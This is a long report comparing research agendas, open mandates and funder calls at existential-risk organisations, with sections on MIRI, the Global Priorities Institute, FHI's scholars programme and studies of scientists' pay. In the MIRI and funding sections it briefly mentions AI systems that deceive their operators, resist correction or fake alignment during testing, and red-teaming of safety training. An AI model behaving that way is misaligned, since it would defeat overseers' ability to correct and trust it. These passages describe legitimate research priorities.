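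Cotton-Barratt favoured a lot of explicit discussion of people's reasons, ideally without a commitment to reach an answer. He admitted that his dislike of the drawbacks might make him too reluctant to be explicit. He expected his own programme to settle on a written theory as it matured. He believed the institute as a whole had even less of a written theory than his programme did, and guessed that Bostrom shared his reluctance to be explicit.

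Max Daniel thought almost every research organisation should plan explicitly and usually publish the plan, mainly because publication makes leaders think harder. He distinguished this from the daily prioritising that Lukas Gloor had defended. Someone with good judgement can decide whether to accept a speaking invitation, but daily work may never prompt them to ask how they would know if a whole programme was failing. He had seen managers try to evaluate a programme after some years, only to find that nobody had recorded how its participants were doing at the start. Daniel added that leaders more experienced than him tended to disagree, and that he had moved somewhat towards their view.

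Matt Lerner had just finished a project with one of the ten largest American foundations, where staff expressed everything as a diagram of causes and effects. Small diagrams saved busy people from reading long memos. But he also saw pages filled with tiny boxes and arrows, apparently because management had ordered staff to use diagrams even where they made no sense. He still favoured them, with a limit of about twenty boxes. Another participant suggested that one reason such diagrams are rare is that staff who have invested years in a subject may not want to discover that it leads nowhere, and may fear for their funding if they say so.

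The exchange amounts to informed opinion, because nobody in it compared organisations that had written theories of impact with similar ones that did not. Nearly all the participants wanted researchers to think about how their work would have an effect, but they differed over how far to trust judgement that people cannot fully put into words. A director may feel equally confident whether her unspoken judgement is good or bad. Forcing it into a diagram loses information if it is good, but colleagues can correct a bad judgement only once she has tried to explain it.

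### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. MIRI released its technical agenda in December 2014 (*Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). The agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), argued that researchers should understand in theory how to make a smarter-than-human system safe before anyone builds one.

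Soares and Fallenstein compared the problem to computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, in which a program searches the tree of all possible moves and replies. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers who understand it know what their shortcuts are meant to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted this kind of theory for intelligent agents in general.

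They fixed six topics:

- how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself;
- how it should identify its best available action;
- how it should reason about logical facts that it lacks the capacity to work out;
- how it can reason reliably about agents more intelligent than itself;
- how to design an agent that does not resist correction;
- how an agent could learn what people value.

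The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the second topic. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose a computer program plays against an exact copy of itself. Standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed, which leads the program to defect. But the copy will do whatever the program does, so the program would do better to cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that leads the program to cooperate here and also covers harder cases, such as an opponent that makes the same choice only 98 per cent of the time.

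Soares and Fallenstein chose these topics partly because they thought people could not safely leave the work to early smarter-than-human machines. A machine with an incentive to deceive its operators is a poor choice to study how to remove that incentive. The topics also had open problems that researchers could start on immediately, and few people were working on them. The two researchers left out the mathematical verification of computer programs, which they thought crucial, because it already had an active research community. They also wanted work that would do more to make systems safe than to make them powerful.

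None of these criteria concerns who would use the results. The nuclear researcher in the slides begins with people who have a decision to make, while Soares and Fallenstein began with a technical problem and worked back to the theory it seemed to require. Their path to impact therefore had a gap near the end, where the companies or governments building advanced AI would have to adopt designs based on the theory. They saw part of this problem and warned that people might build very powerful systems from poorly understood shortcuts before the theory was ready.

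MIRI wrote its agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), largely to attract researchers. It also published an annotated bibliography and a supporting paper on each of the agenda's six topics, and presented the packet as a guide for people eager to begin. Soares and Fallenstein called the agenda a "call to arms" and wanted more work on the subject whether or not it followed their approach.

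In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI described how its main focus had changed since its founding:

| Period | Main focus |
|---|---|
| From 2000 | Building smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible |
| From about 2003 | The alignment problem |
| About 2006–2012 | Building communities concerned with existential risk and clear reasoning |
| 2013–2016 | The theory in the 2014 agenda, and helping the wider alignment field to start well |
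| 2017–2020 | New alignment research that relied heavily on engineering |
| 2021–2022 | Looking for better plans, with small-scale support for both earlier programmes |
| From 2023 | Policy and public communication, with some research |

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He was not referring to the 2014 agenda, which MIRI had moved away from earlier but still supported on a small scale. But in the strategy update, Malo Bourgon, the chief executive, was gloomy about all the technical work. He wrote that researchers, including those at MIRI, had made little progress compared with what the problem was likely to require. He also wrote that politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously in 2023 than MIRI expected. MIRI now hoped for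 an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) confirmed that policy and communication came first, though technical research would continue. In a footnote to the strategy update, one staff member dissented, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength over the longer term and that its experience with the 2014 topics could help regulators develop safety standards. MIRI's governance team also later produced an agenda, which appears on the EA Forum page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* and promises "actionable research questions".

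### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford studied how people with limited resources could do the most good. Greaves and MacAskill (2017) wrote *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* mainly for academics who might want to work at or with the institute. They put comparing the importance of different causes first. By February 2019 the order had changed, and Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2019) opened *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* with longtermism, roughly the view that the best actions are those that do most for the very long-run future.

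The Global Priorities Institute had a broad theory of change. In one version of its research agenda, it described high-quality academic research on the agenda's questions as a prerequisite for getting many people to set priorities by effectiveness. It therefore used the agenda to recruit. Staff looked for academics with related interests and invited them to two-day workshops on the areas the agenda named. The 2020 version listed fairly broad themes and left the specific questions to individual projects. A philosopher at the institute had to work within a theme, but did not have to set out the steps from each paper to its impact.

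The agenda also shows that an organisation can direct people to a question without telling them what to conclude. Its first items in 2019 were whether longtermism is correct and whether the continued existence of humanity would be good at all. David Thorstad, one of the institute's own researchers, later published papers arguing that reducing existential risk may be worth far less than its advocates claim.

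In November 2024 the Global Priorities Institute (2024) replaced its joint agenda with separate ones for philosophy, economics and psychology. Eva Vivalt, the director, said that they were mainly for researchers elsewhere, and that the institute would have put far less effort into documents for its own use. She expected most of the institute's impact to come through outside academics, since even its junior researchers would eventually take posts at other universities. She also said that recent hires had helped to shape the new topics. The agendas therefore partly reflected what people already there wanted to study, which makes them closer to an open mandate than they appear.

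Publishing the agendas exposed the institute's reasoning to criticism. Within an hour, a reader questioned the claim that critical decisions about pandemics, nuclear conflict and AI depend on human psychology. He thought such decisions depended mostly on institutions, politics and economics, and that psychologists should make up perhaps 5 to 20 per cent of any team studying them. Lucius Caviola, a psychologist at the institute, replied that his work already took account of social settings. Another reader said the agendas would help graduate students looking for a dissertation topic, but had not realised outsiders were the intended audience.

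The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025. Its closing page lists many papers in philosophy, economics and psychology, many of them in peer-reviewed journals, along with 20 academic workshops and 14 university placements for people from its economics training programme. These are good signs for the early part of the chain, in which academics take up the subject, but they do not show whether anyone sets priorities differently as a result. The page gives no reason for the closure, so the closure is not evidence for or against the agenda.

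### What a failed agenda shows

MIRI's experience is the better test, since its leaders said openly that they had lost hope in one research programme and seen too little progress in the rest. Blaming focus itself would require knowing what the same people would have achieved if each had chosen their own questions, and no such comparison exists. The Future of Humanity Institute worked on some of the same problems in the same years, with far more freedom, and did not solve alignment either. MIRI's leaders also thought that most researchers elsewhere were avoiding the hardest parts of the problem. The most likely explanation is that the problem is very hard and MIRI's particular approaches did not work quickly enough.

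Some of the harm, though, came from focus itself. The six topics of 2014 all rested on the assumption that theory could and should come before practice, so if that was wrong, much of the work would lose its value at once. An organisation that hires for one plan may also have the wrong staff for the next. When MIRI turned to policy, a reader of the strategy update asked whether the people it had recruited for their technical knowledge could make the change. Such mistakes matter less in a large field, because other organisations are following other plans. In 2014 few people worked on alignment, so a mistake at MIRI affected a larger share of the whole effort.

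An agenda is also easier to abandon in time if its authors say what would count against it. Soares and Fallenstein asked what would happen if their work proved irrelevant. They answered that any attempt to work in advance carries this risk, and that it was still wiser to start than to leave all the theory to the last minute. Their answer gives no indication of when to stop. They could have added, for instance, that if nobody building AI systems had found a use for the theory after three years, MIRI would reconsider whether theory had to come first.

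## The case for freedom within a fixed mission

Freedom within a fixed mission falls between MIRI's six topics of 2014 and the Future of Humanity Institute's open mandate. Supporters of this arrangement agree with defenders of open mandates that a good researcher usually knows best what to try next, and with defenders of agendas that able people left entirely alone may spend years on questions of little importance.

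Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the best-documented programme of this kind, gave his reasons in an interview for Times Higher Education's *Oxford career oasis gives scholars time to escape tunnel vision* (2021). He thought academic careers push young researchers into established fields, where grants, supervisors and interested colleagues already exist. Important questions that nobody has studied offer none of these, and other academics are slow to credit the first person to work on them. He agreed that academics often do their best work out of curiosity rather than for impact, but he wanted to give them time to become curious about the big problems. On this view, the mission works mostly by changing what researchers find interesting rather than by restricting what they may do.

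### How the Research Scholars Programme worked

The Future of Humanity Institute started its Research Scholars Programme in October 2018. Scholars received a salary for two years and kept most of their time for their own projects. The institute had planned about six posts, but nine people joined the first cohort and ten the second. A third cohort was to start in April 2021, after which the faculty's hiring freeze stopped new intakes.

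The mission was what the Future of Humanity Institute called macrostrategy, the study of which actions today matter most for the long-term future. According to *Research Scholars Programme*, the institute's page for applicants, scholars only had to choose a project by thinking about long-term consequences first. The project did not have to be about macrostrategy or even be research. Scholars had to do some research, but they could also advise a government, write software or set up a new organisation.

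Applicants had to describe two projects and explain why each would be valuable, how they would carry it out and what worried them most about it. These questions resemble the reasoning behind a path-to-impact agenda, but the institute used the answers only to choose people. Successful applicants were free to drop both projects on arrival.

The formal structure had five main parts:

| Element | Timing | What it involved |
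|---|---|---|
| Project cycles | Six weeks each, four a year, optional | A small project of the scholar's choice, with a supervisor |
| Personal advisor | Every two weeks | Discussion of plans, feedback and support |
| Quarterly review | Every three months | A review of progress with an advisory board that the scholar had picked |
| Seminar | Every two weeks | Work in progress, with the other scholars |
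| Major project | Three to six months in the second year | A substantial project of the scholar's choice, preferably with a tangible and useful result |

Under a fixed mission, Marta, the invented virologist, might have used a six-week cycle to finish a short paper on the mousepox episode. In June, her board would have asked why she was reading about nuclear physicists. She could have carried on if she had replied that every science needs a rule for withholding dangerous results. If she had no answer, she would have discovered this six months earlier than she would have under an open mandate.

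These checks were mild. The project cycles were optional, scholars picked their own boards, and the Future of Humanity Institute described the reviews as support, without mentioning any power to stop a project. A scholar who wanted to drift from the mission could have chosen a lenient board and skipped the cycles. The institute expected the programme's surroundings to matter more than its formal structure. Scholars shared an office and daily lunches with several related organisations, and staff introduced them to possible collaborators.

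Cotton-Barratt likewise thought that some of the most important mentoring skills involve passing on a feel for which problems are worth working on. He expected people to learn this better from several strong mentors than from one, because mentoring consists of "a thousand small things" and each mentor is good at different ones. But mentors also pass on their mistakes along with their research taste. If all the scholars absorb the same ideas about what matters from lunch conversations, they may end up with similar projects even when they choose freely.

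### What scholars said about choosing a direction

*What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like* (rosehadshar, 2020) collects comments from about 11 of the programme's first 19 scholars. Rose Hadshar, the programme's project manager, wrote it for people who might apply and warned that the comments were probably not representative, but she included plenty of complaints.

Several scholars liked the freedom best. One had led research at another organisation and wanted to try different directions before settling on a field. Another said the programme's openness let them work only on projects they believed in.

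The most revealing complaint came from a scholar trained in mathematics, who had worked with little supervision before and expected to cope well. In mathematics, the scholar had years of experience, a community of peers and a supervisor who supplied the theorem to aim for, and could tell for certain whether a proof was valid. On the programme, the scholar could use any method from any discipline, but had little experience or guidance for judging whether a paper was good, whether the work was going too slowly or when to change approach.

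A researcher who is free to choose a topic in a pre-paradigmatic field must also choose nearly everything else, including the methods and standards that an established science would supply. This is probably why so many of the complaints were about too little guidance. Some scholars wanted more senior specialists around them, and one missed working towards a common goal in a close team. In the published comments, no one complained that a reviewer had steered anyone away from a topic.

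The structure also had drawbacks. One scholar found that the frequent talks, seminars and sessions got in the way of research, especially in the first year. Another gave fewer talks and went to fewer conferences than in the previous two years at a different organisation, and concluded that scholars needed to be highly self-motivated to seek out people elsewhere. A third thought the programme had done much more for their personal growth and "soft skills" than for their career or impact on the world.

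### Where the first leavers went

Ten scholars left in the autumn of 2020, and eight let the Future of Humanity Institute publish their plans in *Next steps for departing research scholars*. Three took or continued jobs at the institute, in biotechnology, AI safety and the management of the programme. One became an analyst at a research centre on emerging technology, and another became a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford's new Institute for Ethics in AI. Two went on to further degrees, in machine learning and economics. The eighth, Ozzie Gooen, had a $200,000 grant to run a new organisation, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute.

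Carina Prunkl, the postdoctoral fellow, made the kind of change in direction that the programme was meant to allow. She had written her doctorate on the philosophy of physics, and told Times Higher Education that changing research focus after a PhD is hard.

The institute also listed work it was proud of. Scholars had helped write a *Science* paper on which government measures slowed COVID-19 in 41 countries, and an early paper on how a trained AI system might come to pursue a goal of its own. They had also advised the Czech and British governments on the pandemic and the Mexican government on its AI strategy. But the institute chose these examples to illustrate success, and many of the papers had several outside authors, so the list does not show how much the programme added.

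Most of the eight stayed in or near the field, which is a good result if the aim was field-building. But a selective programme admits people who would probably have done well anyway, so the result may be largely a selection effect, due to who was chosen rather than how the programme treated them.

### How it might have failed

When asked to imagine that the programme had made no impact after ten years, Cotton-Barratt pictured scholars doing fairly good work who, on closer examination, would on average have done more if they had never joined. He suggested this might be because ordinary academic pressure is surprisingly good for motivation, or because the programme had created a community that was too inward-looking. He pictured great success as a stream of major new projects, led by scholars who had used the time to think seriously about what was possible.

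A reader of the *Times Higher Education* article made a similar point about pressure, citing a famous early twentieth-century scientist whose day job was assessing inventions, evidently Einstein at the Swiss patent office. But Einstein still chose his own physics questions, so his case suggests at most that some people do well with little time, and is not evidence against letting researchers choose what they study.

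The programme's managers were collecting evidence that could have tested Cotton-Barratt's worry. They recorded what scholars did after leaving and planned to check again a few years later. They also asked scholars how useful the programme had been and what they would otherwise have done. Their most valuable evidence came from comparing scholars with people who had narrowly missed joining, because the two groups are far more alike than scholars and young researchers in general. However, the programme did not publish the data. Cotton-Barratt said in 2020 that he had no plans to publish it because the group was small and he wanted to protect its members' privacy, although he liked the idea of publishing summaries later.

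Even the full data might not have settled the question, because each cohort had only nine or ten people. One scholar who founded an important organisation could outweigh all the rest, and so could an applicant who narrowly missed a place and then founded one.

The programme also gave no degree. One questioner hesitated to recommend it to life scientists, who often need formal credentials to work on biological risks. Cotton-Barratt agreed that this was a drawback for them, but he thought the programme could still suit someone after a PhD, or before one, when it might help them choose a better thesis topic.

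### The summer fellowship of 2020

The institute ran a shorter, more structured version in July and August 2020. Hadshar and Eliana Lorch organised six weeks of remote work for 27 fellows, who ranged from undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers. By default, each fellow had a mentor and a research project, though fellows could work on something other than their application proposal and many spent a lot of time exploring. Mentors worked with 24 of the fellows and came from the institute and from organisations including MIRI and OpenAI. Most mentors met their fellows once a week for 30 to 60 minutes.

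When fellows later rated each part of the fellowship, they valued contact with people who knew the field much more than the tools meant to keep them on track. The organisers scored "harmful" as −1, "neutral" as 0, "valuable" as 1 and "very valuable" as 2. Mentoring averaged 1.73 and introductions to the institute's researchers 1.67. A template for planning the project averaged 0.86, small groups that met to discuss progress 0.81 and a weekly written update 0.74.

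When the organisers asked how another mentor might have helped more, eight fellows said they wanted a mentor with more expertise in their subject. Four wanted more accountability, management or structure, and only one wanted a mentor who was more forceful about research directions.

Fifteen of the 27 fellows reported some difficulty with their mental health that summer, when they were working remotely during the pandemic. Four of them said the fellowship had contributed, two because its commitments were open-ended and it was unclear what would count as success. The organisers wanted future programmes to do more about this. But they expected a single, very clear goal to be hard on other people, and thought the right approach would differ between fellows.

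The organisers judged the fellowship "pretty clearly net positive" but not clearly an outstanding success. They expected more value from changes in career plans, new contacts and new skills than from finished research, for which six weeks was a little short. Four fellows left with a clearer idea of what to study in a PhD or master's degree, and two became less inclined towards a research career, which is also useful to learn. The fellows rated the experience 8.6 out of 10 compared with what they would otherwise have done. However, the organisers admitted that they had made no particular effort to draw out criticism, for instance by allowing anonymous replies, and that this probably made their evaluation too favourable.

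### The same design in funding

A foundation can support this arrangement without employing the researchers. It publishes the problem it cares about, lists the kinds of work it would like to see, and invites people to propose their own projects.

In 2025, Open Philanthropy, the foundation that had become the main funder of the Future of Humanity Institute, invited proposals for technical research on AI safety. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, and more if the applications were good enough. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 research areas in five groups:

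- attacking AI systems on purpose to find out where their safety training fails;
- studying sophisticated misbehaviour, such as a model that pretends to share its developers' aims while they are testing it;
- making the inner workings of models easier to understand;
- finding principled ways to predict how a model will behave;
- alternative approaches, including entirely new ideas for aligning systems far more capable than people.

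Open Philanthropy marked eight of the areas as favourites and warned that three others would face a high bar. It expected to fund some work outside the 21 areas but would give priority to work within them. It said the list leaned towards subjects its own grant evaluators knew and was not meant as a ranking of the most important research. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million.

Alexander Berger, chief executive of the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, wrote in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it had issued such a detailed call because more capable AI models had made safety experiments easier, and because the main shortage had shifted from useful research paradigms to money and people. When the foundation began funding the field a decade earlier, it mostly paid for training programmes and new research centres and gave them a lot of flexibility to explore.

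Berger credits the call with helping to raise the foundation's spending on technical AI safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. That total covers all its giving in the area, so it does not show how much the foundation granted through the call or how much went to ideas outside the list.

Funders issued several more calls in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals, Biosecurity* (2026), which closed in May, named areas such as clean air, protective equipment and safeguards on AI and biotechnology. Another of its calls, for work that builds the field of AI risk, has an "Other" category. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, a notice for the university's researchers, describes this category as open to any type of project that builds capacity to deal with risks from advanced AI. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*, from Schmidt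 Sciences, a foundation that mainly supports academic research, offered up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million and more, for one- to three-year projects on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of frontier AI.

In September, Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives rather than for proposals on listed topics. The initiatives may create research, technologies or institutions. Coefficient Giving is looking for people who move quickly, put impact first and can build a team. This approach is closer to the Research Scholars Programme, although a founder who has to hire staff and raise money will have much less time to explore.

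### Is a list with an "other" category really an agenda?

A sceptic will say that researchers who need money will propose the topics the funder has marked as favourites. Suppose a researcher has two ideas, one on the funder's list and one not. She gives the listed idea a 20 per cent chance of funding and the unlisted one only 5 per cent, though she thinks the unlisted one would be twice as valuable. If she values the listed project at 1, its expected value is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, while the unlisted project's is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. She will spend her time on the listed idea, even though nobody has forbidden the other.

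The 2025 call partly supports the sceptic. One of the three areas that faced a high bar was new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, where an unfamiliar idea would most naturally fit. Such lists also start from what people in the field already think. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page for trainees who would work with the foundation's grantmakers, explains that drafting a section of a future call usually takes a long literature review and opinions from many outsiders. A neglected idea has little literature and few advocates, so it is unlikely to be listed.

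The foundation's size makes this matter more. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) puts its public AI safety grants for 2025 at about $400 million, more than six times the estimate for the next largest funder. A researcher whom the foundation turns down has no other funder of that size to apply to.

However, the call did not require a stated path to impact for each project. Open Philanthropy said only that it might ask applicants to connect their proposals to its two main worries, about AI agents near human level and about systems far beyond it. Applicants chose their own methods and collaborators. Proposing an unlisted idea also took little time, since the first stage asked for 300 words and the foundation aimed to reply within two weeks. Applicants could submit as many ideas as they liked, so a researcher with two ideas did not have to choose between them.

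The call still differs from the Research Scholars Programme in when people choose a project. Scholars received a salary before choosing one, and could abandon the project in the second month without losing the salary. Applicants to the call had to choose a project first and persuade a grantmaker that it was worth funding. The call suits people who already know what they want to do. It is less useful to the people the programme was designed for, who have many ideas and need a year to find out which are any good.

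Calls also distribute only part of this money. The bulletin reports that Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research rather than applications. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the foundation was on course to commit over $1 billion that year to AI safety, security and field-building. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the head of its AI governance team wants to do much more "active grantmaking", in which staff identify a gap and recruit somebody to fill it. When staff choose the gap and then look for the person, they are following an agenda, however much freedom the founder has afterwards.

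Berger warns against a funder that thinks it has all the answers and treats its grantees almost like subcontractors. He contrasts this with Coefficient Giving's older habit of funding any opportunity that does enough good for its cost, regardless of strategy, which leaves room for grantees who know their subject better than the funder does. An "other" category gives researchers real freedom if grantmakers judge unlisted proposals by that standard. The 2025 call offered less freedom because Open Philanthropy had announced that listed areas would come first. The call directed the choice of topic fairly firmly but left most other decisions to the researchers.

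## Does freedom of direction attract better researchers?

The claim that freedom attracts better researchers can mean that it brings in more applicants, that it brings in better ones, or that it lets an employer hire the same people for less money. Any of these could be true without the others. An institute that promises complete freedom might get hundreds of extra applications from people it would never hire, or it might get no extra applications and still save a fifth of its wage bill. The Research Scholars Programme turned away most of the people who applied, but that alone doesn't show that able researchers want freedom.

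### Do scientists accept lower pay for freedom?

If scientists value freedom, jobs that offer it should pay less. A simple comparison of salaries can suggest the opposite, because employers compete hardest for the best scientists, who can get both more freedom and more money. Scott Stern avoided this problem by comparing job offers that the same person received at the same time. For *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), he surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral post and looking for a long-term job. His main sample covers 164 offers to 66 people who each had more than one.

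Two hypothetical biologists illustrate the problem. Ana, who is in high demand, has two offers of £72,000 from firms that let their scientists publish and one of £80,000 from a firm that doesn't. Ben, who is less sought after, has one offer of £50,000 with publishing and two of £55,000 without. Both would have to take a pay cut to publish. Yet the average offer is about £64,700 with publishing and about £63,300 without, because Ana received most of the offers that allowed it. The pay cut appears only when each person's offers are compared with one another.

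The economist Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, a set of lecture slides, puts Stern's reasoning into a formula for the salary *w* that a firm offers:

*w* = *γβ*₀ + *γ*(*φβ* − *α*)*S*

Here *γ* is the scientist's ability, and *β*₀ is what each unit of ability is worth to a firm that runs its research in secret. *S* is 1 if the firm takes part in open science and 0 otherwise. Open science may raise researchers' productivity by *β* per unit of ability, and they receive a share *φ* of that gain in their pay. *α* measures how much they enjoy open science for its own sake. When one person compares an open firm with a secretive one, *γβ*₀ is the same in both offers, so the difference in pay is *γ*(*φβ* − *α*). This is negative if the scientist's taste for open science outweighs her share of the productivity gain.

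Stern found that the difference was negative, and it remained so when he left out university jobs. He also checked whether rejected offers resembled accepted ones, and whether people with several offers resembled those with only one. According to Williams, they did in both cases.

This is good evidence that some scientists will give up salary for something open science offers, but weaker evidence about freedom of direction. Stern measured whether the employer allowed publishing, how strongly it rewarded publishing, and whether new recruits could continue their postdoctoral projects. Only the last concerns the choice of topic. An organisation can set every question its staff work on and still let them publish the answers. The Future of Humanity Institute did nearly the reverse, since its researchers chose their own questions but left many of the results in private documents. Williams also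 raises the possibility that some biologists accepted lower pay because publications would help them get a better job later. If so, an institute that offered freedom without publications would save less on salaries.

Scientists earn less in universities than in industry, but the gap overstates how much pay they give up for freedom, because different people choose each job. *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* finds that the gap shrinks from 28 to 13 per cent after adjusting for these differences, so selection accounts for more than half of it. An existential-risk institute would therefore probably struggle to hire scientists from industry at 28 per cent below their current pay.

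### Do abler scientists want it more?

An employer that restricts its researchers could lose the best ones first. Suppose it offers £5,000 a year above the going rate to make up for a ban on publishing. A scientist who would want £2,000 to give up publishing will accept, while one who would want £10,000 will go elsewhere. If the scientists who value publishing most are usually the better researchers, the employer ends up with weaker staff even though it pays more.

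*The Price of Silence* supports this with a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists about industry research jobs that allow or restrict publishing. The extra pay they required to give up publishing varied widely, and some required none. Scientists with more ability and better training required more, as did those who valued publishing as a way to advance knowledge rather than mainly as a way to get jobs. The survey asked about jobs the scientists were considering, whereas Stern's biologists had real offers, but its sample is much larger.

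ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job*, a business school's account of research co-authored by Henry Sauermann, reports that high-ability graduates who joined startups earned roughly 20 per cent less than their peers in established firms. They placed a high value on autonomy and on working with the newest technology. So many people wanted these jobs that startups could pick the most talented. The same pattern may not hold for an existential-risk institute that offers an open mandate, because a startup's engineers do not usually choose the company's purpose, and their autonomy is closer to freedom within a fixed mission. The technology may also have attracted them as much as the autonomy did.

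Scientists differ a great deal in how much they want freedom. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, surveyed over 400 doctoral students in science and engineering about independence, publishing, peer recognition and interest in basic research. The students who preferred a career in industry cared less about these things and more about salary and resources. Most of the students had not yet taken jobs, so habits picked up at work cannot alone explain the differences. An institute that offers freedom and modest pay will therefore appeal to some scientists more than others, but the survey does not show that those scientists are better at research or at reducing existential risk.

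Researchers who join an institute for its freedom may also come to value that freedom less within a few years. BioTechniques' *The real reasons PhDs are leaving academia* describes a later study in which Roach and Sauermann followed 854 doctoral students at 39 American research universities. In 2010, when the study began, 80 per cent were interested in an academic research career. Three years later 55 per cent still were, and another 5 per cent had become interested. The fall was partly due to changes in what students wanted, including less interest in basic research and in the freedom to choose projects, and not to pessimism about the academic job market.

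None of these studies sampled existential-risk researchers, who may value freedom differently from other scientists because many of them care a great deal about one outcome. A person who thinks an engineered pandemic is likely within twenty years may gladly give up choosing her own topic if she trusts her employer to choose well, but may demand more freedom than an ordinary biologist would if she doesn't.

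### The cost of moving people to a set topic

Researchers who join a path-to-impact agenda work on its questions, which are rarely the ones they were already studying. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, measured how much it takes to persuade scientists to switch topics. The US National Institutes of Health, the world's largest funder of biomedical research, mostly lets scientists propose their own projects. It also runs competitions on narrow topics, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children, and typically sets aside $2 million to $3 million for each.

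Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) compares the topics of 453 of these competitions from 2006 to 2009 with scientists' earlier publications and looks at who applied. Money attracted some extra applicants, but similarity to past work mattered far more. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile for similarity affected whether scientists applied roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. Scientists whose work was broadly related to a topic were therefore much less likely to apply than those already working on almost the same thing.

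Myers then estimated how much funding it would take to get scientists to change direction. He inferred this from how much money each competition offered, how far each scientist would have had to move from their existing research, and who chose to enter. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) puts the figure at roughly $4 million in expected funding for a 30 per cent change in a scientist's research, which is much more than the agency awards under any of its common types of grant.

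He also asked whether the winners did what the agency wanted. Stronger applicants win more often and publish more anyway, so he compared proposals of equal quality that had different chances of success because of unrelated limits on the agency's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the chosen topic. Both effects faded after four to five years.

The $4 million is not a reliable guide to what an existential-risk organisation would have to pay. It is research funding, which covers staff and equipment as well as the scientist's time. Most of the people Myers studied had also specialised for many years, while a 26-year-old philosopher, for example, has no laboratory to convert. But the result suggests that an agenda will mostly attract people who already work near its topics, and a young field has few of them. Researchers who change topics for a grant may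 also return to their earlier work when it ends.

An open mandate removes only part of the difficulty of changing subject. An immunologist who joins an existential-risk institute has made a large change even if she chooses her own questions. Freedom helps most if she can start from what she knows and move gradually. Myers is surprised that the major funding agencies provide almost no money just for changing direction, since they nearly always expect research in return. The Research Scholars Programme came close to offering that kind of funding.

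One of Myers's findings counts against the case for freedom. Myers (2020) estimated how much research each grant produced and concluded that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost of targeting. Setting the topic did not drive away the best people in this case. Perhaps productive scientists with large laboratories can take on a new topic without giving up the old one. An employer therefore cannot assume that people willing to work on its questions lack good ideas of their own.

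### Application numbers in the field

The Future of Humanity Institute's programmes certainly drew many applicants for few places:

| Intake | Applications | People who joined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research Scholars Programme, first cohort | About 150 | 9 | 6% |
| Research Scholars Programme, second cohort | About 250 | 10 | 4% |
| Summer fellowship, 2020 | About 300 | 27 | 9% |

A few people declined offers, so the share of applicants who received one was slightly higher than the table suggests.

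These ratios depend on the number of places as well as the programme's appeal. If the institute had been able to pay 25 scholars in the second cohort, it would have accepted 10 per cent of the same applications, and the programme would have looked less sought after even though its appeal was unchanged.

Besides freedom, the programme offered scholars a two-year salary, a connection with Oxford, well-known colleagues and a mission many of them already cared about. One scholar praised its "funding, flexibility, and university affiliation". Another had applied partly to work out career plans and look after their health. A third arrived with a fairly specific idea of what to study and liked having a good place for independent work. A fourth singled out the research freedom and "space to explore". All four chose an open programme, but only some wanted the freedom to look for a new question.

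Applications to the scholars' programme rose by about two thirds between the two cohorts, although it offered much the same freedom both times. Something else must explain most of the rise, such as better publicity, a growing reputation or more people interested in the field. The more structured summer fellowship drew even more applications, but it differed from the scholars' programme in too many other ways to show that applicants prefer structure.

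An organisation with several similar posts could run a better test. It could advertise half of them with a set question and half with a free choice of question, at the same salary and in the same office, and randomly decide which version each visitor to its website sees. It could then count the applications to see whether freedom draws more people, and ask assessors who do not know which version each applicant saw to judge whether it draws better ones. It could also vary the salary to find out whether offering freedom saves money. With a few hundred applicants, the organisation could detect a large difference in numbers, but probably not a small difference in quality.

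### Programmes built around mentors

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) trains early-career AI safety researchers by pairing them with mentors. Trainees usually work within their mentor's research area, so they have less choice of direction than the Oxford scholars had. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications rose roughly twentyfold over three years and that the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Harvard admits about 4 per cent of applicants, so MATS is about as selective as the second cohort of the Research Scholars Programme was.

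Interest in AI safety grew enormously during those years, so the Oxford numbers are not good evidence that freedom attracts people, nor are the MATS numbers good evidence that mentors with agendas do. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies how language models work, told Transformer that it had become a "super, super hot topic" and that universities had no trouble finding students either. PIBBSS, a more exploratory fellowship that brings people from other disciplines into AI safety, recruits during the same boom, so a rise in its applications would not isolate the effect of freedom any better.

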